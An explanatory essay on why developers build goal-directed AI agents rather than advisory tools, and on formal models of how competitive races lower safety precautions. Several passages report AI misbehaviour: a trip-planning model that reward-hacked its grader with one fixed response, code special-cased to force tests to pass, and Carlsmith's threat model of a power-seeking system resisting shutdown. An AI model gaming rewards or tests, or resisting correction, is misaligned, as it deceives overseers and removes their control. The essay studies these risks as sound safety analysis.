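# Why developers build AI agents to pursue their preferences, and how competition affects the care they take

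## What it means to build an agent that pursues its maker's preferences

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as sending messages, spending money or editing files, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Most agents sold today run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop these models and try to shape what the agents running on them pursue. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked why developers want such systems, and whether competition makes developers careless about the goals their agents end up with.

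OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who has meetings near Canary Wharf in London from 15 to 18 March and needs flights from San Francisco, a hotel and ground transport. The user tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. The assistant replies with its understanding of the task (non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a ceiling of $4,000, all reservations within 24 hours) and asks for corrections before it starts spending. A system that only advises would return a list of flights and hotels, and the user would choose and pay.

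The advising system is tool AI: it gives information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. The booking system is a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions because it expects them to bring about certain outcomes and carries them out itself. If the advising system wrongly assumes that the user doesn't mind a layover, the user wastes a minute reading the wrong list, but if the booking system makes the same mistake, it buys a ticket the user doesn't want.

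Goal-directedness comes in degrees. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, AI Impacts' analysis of the case that AI might end humanity, deliberately uses a weak definition, under which a goal-directed system systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. People meet this definition even when their choices are inconsistent. Horses also meet it weakly, and AI Impacts remarks that a horse is plausibly worth more to the economy than one that zealously optimised for something. The booking agent is near the weak end of this range because its goal is small and ends when the trip is booked.

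An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its models to have, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests count but who give no orders. Economists usually represent what a principal wants as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the bare mathematical sense, a preference is just an ordering of two options, such as one flight over another. The ordering can represent a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment that one option is better, and these can easily differ. A traveller may like the late flight, always book the early one, and believe on reflection that a video call would have been better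 than either.

### How an agent gets its goals

Goal specification is everything a developer or user does to determine what an agent pursues. Present-day agents get their goals from reward during training, a written statement of principles, and the user's instructions.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Planner-R1* (2025) applies this method to trip planning. The agent receives a reward only once the plan is finished. The plan earns a reward of one if it has the right format, meets the constraints in the user's request (such as departure and return dates), and obeys common-sense rules that nobody states to the agent, such as that two legs of a journey cannot overlap. Otherwise it earns nothing. This score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the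 principal wants, and it omits whatever its designers did not think to check. For example, a hotel above a nightclub scores as well as a quiet one unless somebody has written a rule about noise.

Training can also produce a model that exploits the gap between a measure and what its designers want. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes early experiments with an existing scoring scheme for travel plans, which checked a set of easy constraints before any hard ones. The model learned to get a high score by giving every query the same response, which satisfied some of the easy constraints and then called the function that ended the conversation. Scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture is called reward hacking, and it is easy to detect when the response never changes. The researchers fixed the scheme by pairing each easy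 constraint with a hard one, which was checked only if the easy one was satisfied.

Where nobody can write a scoring rule, developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the predicted verdict serves as the reward. The method needs some assumption about how choices reveal wants. The most common one is that a person picks option c with probability

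P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choices are random; as β grows they approach perfection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human error is systematic as well as noisy. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, for example, and they respond to how a question is framed. A system that reads their choices through this formula will therefore mistake some of their errors for tastes. Nor do the people doing the comparing usually report what they themselves would want as users. They answer narrower questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions.

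Written principles can cover things that no scoring rule mentions. For the London trip, OpenAI requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Askell and Carlsmith rely more on judgment than on rules. They ask the model to consider a principal's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and background wishes the person might never think to mention. In their example, a user asks the model to edit some code "so the tests don't fail". The user probably wants working code, so if the model finds no general fix, they want it to say so rather than write special cases that force the tests to pass.

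Developers still have to train the model to follow a text of this kind. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. But Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the company explains little about how this works. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and never covers every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

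OpenAI argues that a model needs more guidance than "be helpful and safe", however intelligent it is, because what counts as helpful depends on context and value judgments, and intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. That seems right, and even a long document of principles leaves some of these judgments open. A booking agent may have a principle of avoiding bad surprises, for example, but whether a six-hour layover at half the price counts as one depends on the traveller.

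An agent therefore depends heavily on the user's own words, which are a poor guide if it takes them literally. OpenAI warns of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. A subtler problem is that requests can rule out options the user would gladly accept. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller might happily accept a lower rating at less than half the price, but cannot say how much lower until they see the actual restaurants.

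Zhang and colleagues measured the loss with a simulated traveller whose tastes the agent could discover only by asking questions or showing plans, ten times at most. Less than 1% of the plans the traveller would have accepted fit the literal wording of the opening requests, with each plan weighted by how far it cleared the traveller's threshold. None of the 14 agent systems raised that figure above 32%, while adding a single missing trade-off to the request raised it to about 54%. The agents mostly asked about preferences, although showing concrete plans outside the original request worked better for the same number of turns. The researchers built every test case around a trade-off worth finding, so an ordinary request would lose less than these numbers suggest. The simulated traveller's choices matched those of most human participants in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the twelfth was a tie.

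### Why the copy is always partial

That simulated traveller had fixed tastes, so a better conversation could in principle have recovered all of them. Real people are harder because they have not yet formed some of the preferences an agent would need to copy when they make the request.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. One traveller had a sense of the sort of hotel she liked but said, "I don't know how to tell the system what I want." Another was looking for child-friendly restaurants and ruled one out after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever been in. Quiet had not been one of the traveller's criteria until then. The travel agents had ways to learn preferences that clients had not stated. One always asked new clients about a memorable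 past trip, and concluded from a story about dinner in Paris that food mattered a great deal to the client. The sample is small and the travellers were trying out software from 2024, so the interviews are better evidence about people than about current AI agents.

Instead of asking users what they want, an agent could infer their preferences from their past behaviour, as *Behavior2Trip* (2026) does. Users then don't have to put their preferences into words. But past behaviour reflects the circumstances in which it took place, so a record of ten years of business trips would be little help in planning a honeymoon.

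Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the general argument. Preferences are incomplete. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom may rank neither above the other without considering them equal. A reward function cannot represent this, because it assigns every option a number and any two numbers can be compared. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, adapt to what is available or deliberately acquire new tastes. It is then unclear which preferences an agent should serve, and an agent that serves only the current ones may end up changing them. What people prefer also varies with context, so a score learned from one kind of judgment is unlikely to hold for another. Preferences depend on other people too; a parent's preferences, for example, depend on how their child is doing.

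Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of options leaves out those reasons. Suppose two travellers both choose a non-stop flight, one for fear of missing a meeting and the other to cut emissions. If they are then offered a connecting flight that arrives a day early, the first may switch, but the second has no reason to. An agent that had copied only their rankings could not tell the two travellers apart.

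They accept that reward can be suitable in narrow settings, such as travel planning, where they argue that people usually know how to weigh one value against another and a single score does limited harm. The restaurant results suggest that this concession is a little generous, since people may well know how to trade rating against price with the menu in front of them but be unable to tell an agent beforehand.

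For broader assistants, they propose a different target, the standards appropriate to the assistant's role. A good assistant does not presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person, and respects the interests of others. They think much existing feedback training already works this way, even if its practitioners describe it differently. The proposal addresses the philosophical objection better than the practical one, because somebody still has to spell out, or teach by example, what a good travel assistant does, and a developer in a hurry can do that badly too.

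### Whose preferences

"Its maker's preferences" is also a simplification, because at least four parties have a stake in what an agent pursues. Suppose a travel website rents a model and uses it to run a booking agent under the website's own name. The developer that trained the model wants to keep the website as a customer and avoid scandals. The website may want to fill the hotels that pay it the best commission, while the user wants a decent room at a fair price. People who live under the flight path, whom nobody has consulted, also have preferences.

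Developers settle these conflicts by ranking whose instructions take priority. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the instructions of the business customer, then those of the user. (OpenAI calls the business customer "the developer", but here that word always means the company that makes the model.) In one of OpenAI's examples, a shopper asks for a competitor's product after the shop has told its assistant not to bring up competitors. The approved reply steers the shopper back to the shop's own products. However, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users, and Shany reads its constitution as generally placing the company's own interests above those of the other two. Both companies tell their models to avoid harming the affected public, but the public can't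 give the models instructions. This matters when a goal that benefits a firm harms everyone else.

A developer therefore builds agents mostly to pursue other people's preferences, because those people pay for the agents, but it sets limits for its own reasons.

### Three claims to test

The worry about competition runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

The first claim is that developers gain more from a system that acts than from one that only advises. AI Impacts, for instance, expects some goal-directed behaviour to be valuable in ways that other systems cannot replace. The second is that developers speed each other up through competitive pressure, which is the loss a developer expects if it moves more slowly or more carefully than its rivals. The third is that speed reduces care over goals, so that a hurried developer checks its scoring rules less closely, tests its principles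 on fewer cases, or releases an agent that makes bookings before asking for approval.

Any of these claims could be true and the next one false. A monopolist might find agents very profitable and still take its time. Two rivals might compete on price and features but spend as much as before on getting the goals right, especially if customers stop using an agent that books the wrong flight. Sales figures can help test the first claim, and release dates can help test the second. Testing the third requires evidence of what developers do to their agents' goals when they are short of time, which is much harder to observe from outside.

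## Arguments and estimates: why an agent may be worth more than a tool

Much of the debate over whether agents are worth building goes back to a proposal to do without them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent.

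Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another. The independent researcher Gwern quotes the argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* before disputing it. Karnofsky divided such software into two steps. First, the program calculates which action would most increase some quantity, based on its data. Then a tool explains the result to the user, including the likely consequences and the runners-up, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, so a program can do the calculation without acting on it. Karnofsky expected a tool with general intelligence to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, since a program that only reports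 its calculations has no reason to trick anyone into following them.

If he is right, a tool and an agent planning the same trip to London could find the same flights and hotel. The agent would add only the booking, so its extra value would depend on how much the booking is worth.

### What human approval costs

Gwern thinks it is worth a great deal, because people are slow and expensive. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction h of the time goes on a step that stays the same, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

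1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Gwern's example is a share-trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Here h is one half, so the factor never exceeds two, however large s becomes.

Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, five for computing and five for human review. Making the computer ten times faster cuts the total to 5.5 seconds, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it only to 5.05. Removing the reviewer helps more as the computer gets faster. It makes the decision twice as fast with the original computer, eleven times as fast with the computer that is ten times faster, and about a hundred times as fast with the fastest one. Gwern therefore expects firms to replace people even with systems that are worse in other respects, and to find it hard to step in when something goes wrong, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital.

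Human approval can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, a person teams up with a chess program. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested, and this still helped them win. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. People who routinely approve a machine's choices may also lose the skill to judge them. This weakens Karnofsky's safety argument, because a tool is safer than an agent only while somebody is really checking what it recommends.

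Trading and chess are favourable examples for agents, however, because results arrive quickly and are easy to score, so a firm can tell when its human reviewer has become a burden. In other fields, human review may take up very little of the total time. Gwern describes a tool that predicts which chemical compounds will make useful drugs and leaves the trials to doctors. If the trials take five years and reading the predictions takes a week, automating the reading saves almost no time.

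A firm can also reduce the time spent on review without abolishing it. It might approve a budget once, check a sample of actions, or require confirmation only for large purchases. If it cut review from half of the total time to a twentieth, the maximum speed-up would rise from twofold to twentyfold. OpenAI's example of the London trip works roughly like this, with one confirmation followed by several bookings. Saving time is a good reason to build a system that acts, but a much weaker reason to let it act without limits.

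Gwern also makes the simpler economic point that customers want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination and would happily skip the driving. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but says the demand for them will remain.

### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Karnofsky's two-step picture implies that the tool calculates as well as the agent. Gwern denies this, arguing that agents will also be better at learning and working things out.

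There is an informal proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. Even then, the proof compares only the best possible systems. It does not show how large the gap is, or whether a developer with a fixed budget could benefit from it.

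The more persuasive argument is that a system that can choose its own training examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the highest price a customer will pay, between zero and £1,000. To find the limit to within a pound, it needs on the order of a thousand answers if it sees only randomly chosen prices, but only ten if it can start at £500 and halve the remaining range with each answer. In toy problems like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

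Some tasks may be almost impossible to learn from passive data. A collection of random robot-arm movements will probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studies the collection has no success to learn from. A system that tries its best guess and adjusts can gradually improve. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, exploring positions that never appeared in the human games.

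These examples support a narrower conclusion than Gwern's. They show that a system benefits from making choices while it learns, but not that it needs the power to act for a customer afterwards. A Go program that has played millions of games against itself can be used only to suggest moves to a human player. A travel system could likewise practise on simulated bookings and then leave every real purchase to the user. Developers might therefore have good reason to train a system as an agent but sell it as a tool.

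Passive learning has also achieved more than the essay suggests when it describes a tool as stuck with its best guess from a fixed set of data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict text, and Gwern comments on how well it could imitate agents. Large language models still acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at finishing tasks. But GPT-3 is also a problem for Karnofsky, because if prediction alone can produce a passable imitation of an agent, the line between calculating and acting may be harder to maintain than it is in Google Maps.

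Even where tools and agents can be kept distinct, the owner of a good tool has a reason to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a person asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the energy, money and influence they have. The AI is also one of their resources, and it may be better at its work than anything else they own, so the best plan could be to let the AI carry it out. If so, an owner who refuses has to settle for a plan they know is worse.

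### Usefulness, technique and accident

Gwern treats the advantage of agents as close to a law of engineering. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) more cautiously asks whether there will be strong incentives to build systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world. He means systems whose model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system would be a much more sophisticated agent than one that books flights. It could work out, for example, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

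Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness. Planning is a general way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar situation with little room for trial and error. Selling a new product and running a scientific experiment both have this structure, as do many of the smaller jobs involved, such as gathering information and allocating money. Carlsmith adds that even a system that only answers questions may benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. If planning systems turned out to have no special advantage at the tasks people care about, he would find this "a substantial source of comfort".

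The techniques available may also lead developers to build agents for tasks that do not strictly need them. Developers lack large amounts of training data for many useful tasks, so the most efficient approach may be to build one system that learns new tasks quickly. They might train a general planner, perhaps in a simulated world with many other AI systems, and then adapt it to each job. The system would learn much of what it knows about the world from text on the internet, which would make it hard to keep it ignorant of its own situation.

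Finally, agency may appear as a by-product of training. A system trained intensively to predict text could learn to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and its designers might be unable to tell. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call this emergent agency. They mention the discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a request greatly improved the reasoning of large language models, an ability nobody had set out to build. Step-by-step reasoning would help an agent with a long task, although a system can reason this way without having any goal of its own.

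Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives, and illustrates his usage with tables. If people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he calls this an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, a developer wants an agent if agents are useful, but if agents are merely the cheapest thing to train, or an accident of training, the developer may end up with one it never wanted and would gladly swap for a tool at the same price.

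### How much agency a task needs

Carlsmith also raises one of the better objections to his own argument. People do many jobs by planning with a broad understanding of their situation, so they expect a machine to need the same abilities to do those jobs. He thinks the track record of such predictions is "quite poor". When he wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft used high-level planning, though one might have expected both tasks to require it. Self-driving cars managed with very little understanding of the world beyond the road.

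This objection leaves most of the commercial incentive in place, because a passenger wants the car to arrive whether or not its software understands cities. But it does undermine the assumption that a valuable job needs a sophisticated strategist.

A developer could also divide a job between several simpler systems. Carlsmith imagines automating the long-term planning of a company's chief executive this way. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first will rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. The combined system is an agent with the objective of raising the company's earnings, even though no single part has that objective. A practical benefit of dividing the job is that people can do some of the parts, such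 as judging the plans, though the company might stop using a human panel if it decided that waiting for it took too long.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) draws on the advantages of specialisation to suggest that general intelligence could come as a comprehensive collection of AI services, without a single rational agent at the centre. Gwern summarises this as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The prediction has some merit, since specialisation is profitable in human factories, and a specialised system may need less planning and less awareness of its surroundings. But Carlsmith observes that many of Drexler's arguments are aimed at agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals. Those arguments don't rule out ordinary agents with limited tasks, such as a system that books flights, which is both a narrow service and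 an agent.

AI Impacts makes a related point with its example of a horse, which may be worth more to the economy than a zealous optimiser. Employers usually want staff who pursue a target within ordinary limits and stop when told to, and buyers of AI may want the same. If so, the market would reward mild goal-directedness, and the evidence that agents are profitable would do little to show that extremely goal-directed ones are too.

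Rohin Shah, one of the researchers whose objections Carlsmith set out to answer, has questioned the inference that because users have goals, the AI must have them too. People want AI to help them achieve their goals, but this requires only that the person and the AI together pursue those goals. A person might decide each morning what a system should do that day, so that it never needs a plan longer than a day. Alternatively, a system could imitate what a skilled person would do, without choosing its actions for their results. But daily instructions become a bottleneck if the system can do a month's work in a morning, and a system that only imitates people will struggle to do better than they do.

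These objections apply to the further claim that agents must be general, far-sighted or single-minded to be worth having. They give a busy traveller no reason to prefer a list of flights to a completed booking.

### Military advantage and prestige

Chan and colleagues judge how agentic a system is by four characteristics: how little the user has to specify about the method, how directly the system affects the world, how much it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. They expect more agentic systems to be more profitable because they need fewer human decisions. Such systems may also find better solutions because nobody has told them which method to use. As evidence, they cite AlphaGo, which played a confusing move against the champion Lee Sedol and went on to win the match.

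Armed forces may want agents for reasons that have little to do with profit. A military might expect an advantage over an adversary that has to wait for human decisions, and once one country acts on this, others may feel they have to follow. Chan and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which each side lowers its precautions because others have done so or might. They note that the UK's defence AI strategy described AI as an area of "geostrategic competition" but set no special controls on more agentic systems. Gwern cites the US Air Force, which had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only after the event.

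The military incentive is unusual because an agent's value depends heavily on what the other side has. Two countries might both prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still build them. Formal models of racing describe this situation in detail. Commanders also have reasons for restraint, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target can harm its own side. The strength of the incentive will therefore depend on how reliable the systems are, as well as how fast they are.

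Prestige also motivates developers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", even though he believed political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has called the creation of beings far more intelligent than humans "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time". Chan and colleagues add that impressive systems help companies recruit the best scientists and help governments display the strength of the state. Prestige explains why people want to build powerful AI, but it is less clearly a reason to build agents rather than tools. Two of AlphaFold's developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a system that predicts protein structures and takes no actions.

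Existing AI systems often don't work, so Chan and colleagues consider whether failures might stop companies from deploying agents. They think this barrier is weak compared with the hype and money behind the technology, and in 2023 they saw little regulation that would prevent deployment. They also reject the idea that these incentives make agents inevitable. A person can campaign to ban a system and also prepare in case the campaign fails.

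### A capable system without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", an alternative to agents that would keep much of their intelligence but have no goals. One component, a world model, generates theories to explain the data, and the other answers questions by working out what those theories imply. Both represent their uncertainty, and researchers could use the resulting probabilities to design experiments without training an agent by reinforcement learning to make discoveries.

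A system that only makes predictions can still affect events. An election forecast, for example, may influence how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system about imaginary situations in which it does not exist or has no effect on events. They also propose a second copy of the system that would withhold a prediction if publishing it would have an unacceptable influence.

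The design is mainly an answer to Gwern's claim that tools will be less intelligent. If it works, a system could understand the world very well without acting in it. It does much less about the disadvantage of needing human approval, since somebody would still have to run the experiment or book the flight. Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more powerful AI safely. The system really competes with agents only in the first use, and the second requires agents to exist.

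LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety. The central condition is consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it gains nothing by steering events. The training data also distinguishes "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", so that the predictor can learn about people's opinions and aims without adopting them. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument shows that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is extremely small. In the same announcement, LawZero acknowledges that the result rests on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test them.

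LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the organisation plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with the system that checks other AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero's website also presents an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment does not test whether a Scientist AI would be safe, or good enough for customers to choose it over an agent.

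LawZero, whose central idea is an AI predictor without goals, maintains that its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, customers pay for more than accuracy, and LawZero is itself looking for ways to let its AI act. When the wider system has to do something, such as run a search, separate code will carry out the action and a guardrail will block any answer that seems too risky. LawZero is also researching more agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

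### An estimate of the gain

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to put a number on the difference for RAND, an American research organisation. The study compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that helps people work. In the other, AI agents can do the work themselves, and firms can create more of them by buying computing power. The two economies start out identical, and their output is

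tools: Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1 − α)

agents: Y = K^α · (A · (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital. The agent economy has an extra term, in which N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers each one can replace, from one to ten.

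Most of the difference comes from how these quantities grow. L follows population, which grows by 0.7% a year at the start and 0.5% by the end. N follows investment in computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. In both economies, research advances technology, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so keeping up the pace takes ever more researchers. Tools multiply each human researcher's output by 1.1 to 1.9. Agents are themselves researchers, each at least as productive as a human, and the economy can create as many as its hardware can run.

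Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The tool economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year, barely more than the 1.8% of an economy without AI. The agent economy grew by an average of 5.8%, a mean advantage of 3.8 percentage points and a median advantage of 2.6. By 2045 the agent economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy. In about 2% of the runs the tool economy came out ahead, by a small margin, because computing power was scarce and the agents were inefficient.

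The figure of 3.6 overstates the typical result because a minority of runs with explosive growth, some ending with output several orders of magnitude higher, pull up the average. Median growth was 4.6% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools. After twenty years at those rates, the economy with agents would be only about 1.7 times as large as the one with tools. The model's results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma let this number vary by a factor of a thousand and described the range as highly speculative.

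Part of the gap also comes from the model's assumptions. Sytsma says it is unsurprising that the agent economy comes out ahead, because the model ties the tool economy to human population growth and frees the agent economy from that limit. In the model, tools can at most nearly double a researcher's output, while the number of agents can keep growing. The gap would be smaller if tools kept improving throughout the twenty years, or if production needed both people and AI. Sytsma treats agents as perfect substitutes for human workers, but cites studies suggesting that present-day AI complements human labour, which is closer to the tool economy.

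The model also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so that agents reliably do what people want, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political resistance. It therefore estimates the benefit of agents that work as intended, and can't show whether building them is wise. Sytsma calculates that the advantages of tools the model leaves out, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's total output in 2025 to make up for the lost growth through 2045, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. Sytsma considers this fairly modest if agents carry a risk of catastrophe.

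Once agents can reproduce themselves, their numbers can grow much faster. In another calculation, reaching that point a year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's output in the median case. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to hurry, as long as hurrying did not make the agents less safe.

A company's reasons are different, because it does not collect the whole gain to society. Suppose an AI agent saves a travel company £10 on every booking. If only one company has the agent, it can keep the £10 or use it to undercut its rivals. Once all its rivals have the agent too, competition will probably force them to pass much of the saving on to travellers, and the developer will earn only what it can charge for the software. The private incentive could therefore be much smaller than the social one.

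A company's gain from an agent could also be larger than the benefit to society. The company may profit by taking customers from a competitor even when the customers are hardly better off, and it may ignore harm to other people. An agent that buys every cheap seat as soon as it goes on sale could be very profitable for its owner, while other travellers pay more for the same flights.

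## Formal models: how racing lowers spending on safety

A company that can take customers from its rivals has a reason to hurry. Since at least 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of how this hurry affects safety. These models can show under which assumptions companies would hurry at the expense of safety and which changes would stop them, but not whether real companies behave this way.

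### Giving up safety to stay ahead

Much of the later work refers back to a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

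score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, meaning how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that at e = 0.4 a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity can exist without hatred, for example when a company expects the winner to take most of the market.

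Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

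With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The second team could then overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so. It values a rival's success at 0.6 times its own, so a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 50% chance of the rival's.

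At e = 0.4, both teams would do better if the leader took every precaution. The leader's expected payoff would double from 0.5 to 1, and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.6. But they can't reach this outcome by themselves, because if the leader took every precaution, the second team could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.8 and expect a payoff above 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner donates a share τ, and firms regard the donations as d times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). A promise to donate half, with d = 0.4, would cut enmity from 1 to 0.625, so a leader ahead by 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues find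 that firms benefit from such a clause in a wide range of cases, provided all competitors sign. However, a firm with a very powerful AI might be able to ignore its promise.

### Why more information can raise the risk

The leader in this example knows exactly how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. The researchers draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

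For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability, a 33% risk when each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk when each team knows both.

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one level of safety for every race it might be in. A small cut in safety would change the result only if the race were very close, but it would add danger in every race the team was going to win anyway, so in this example the cut isn't worth making. When capabilities are public, the leader of a close race knows that it must cut safety to stay ahead. It can't offset that cut by adding safety when its lead is large, because it is already completely safe in those races.

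When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore usually safer than public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer when µ and e are both low. For two teams with µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50%.

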